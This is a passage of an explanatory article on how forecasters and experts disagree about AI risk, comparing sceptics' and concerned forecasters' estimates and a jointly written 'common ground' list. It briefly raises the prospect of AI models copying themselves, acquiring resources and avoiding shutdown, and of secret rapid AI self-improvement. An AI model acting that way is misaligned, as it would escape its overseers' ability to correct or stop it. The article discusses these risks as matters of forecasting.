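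The participants looked for questions that would have answers by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the participants' estimates by only about one percentage point out of 20.

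The two groups' forecasts for the distant future were much closer. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. These outcomes are broader than existential catastrophe, so the 30% isn't directly comparable with the 0.12%. Still, as 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) points out, even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe eventually. Much of their doubt is about whether it could happen this century.

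This tells a reader far more than an average would, including what evidence each side is waiting for. But the organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the two figures don't show what experts typically think. The method also takes months of meetings. Koçak and colleagues argue that language models can recover much the same map of the dispute from public debates. If the maps are accurate, researchers could update them as AI changes.

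A second method is for opponents to write a joint list of points they agree on. In November 2025 the magazine Asterisk published Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues' *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Its authors included the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research and becomes superintelligent. Three of the participants had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. The list has 11 points and also describes many of the remaining disputes. In the table, "strong AGI" means AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them.

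| What they agree on | What they still dispute |
|---|---|
| Strong AGI within the next decade would not be a normal technology | Whether it is likely to arrive that soon |
| AI will probably match experts on most existing tests within a few years | How far high test scores mean that AI can do the corresponding jobs |
| Nobody has solved the problem of making AI follow human values, so people should treat every system as possibly unsafe | Whether other safeguards would still hold against AI much more capable than people |
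| Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic | Whether automating AI research would cause rapid improvement or run into limits such as a lack of real-world data |

They also agree that AI should not control critical systems, that developers should disclose their safety measures and that outside auditors should test their models. The fourth row of the table is the most informative about AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the extinction estimates but still accept that one particular route could end in catastrophe. An undecided reader has more reason to trust that concession than another warning from people who were already alarmed.

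A joint list can still be wrong. All the authors expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. That forecast already looks too cautious, at least in mathematics, where AI systems have solved famous open problems in 2026. The list also records the views of only a handful of self-selected people. A survey like the one Bommasani proposes could cover a random sample of researchers, and would show which points the field as a whole accepts.
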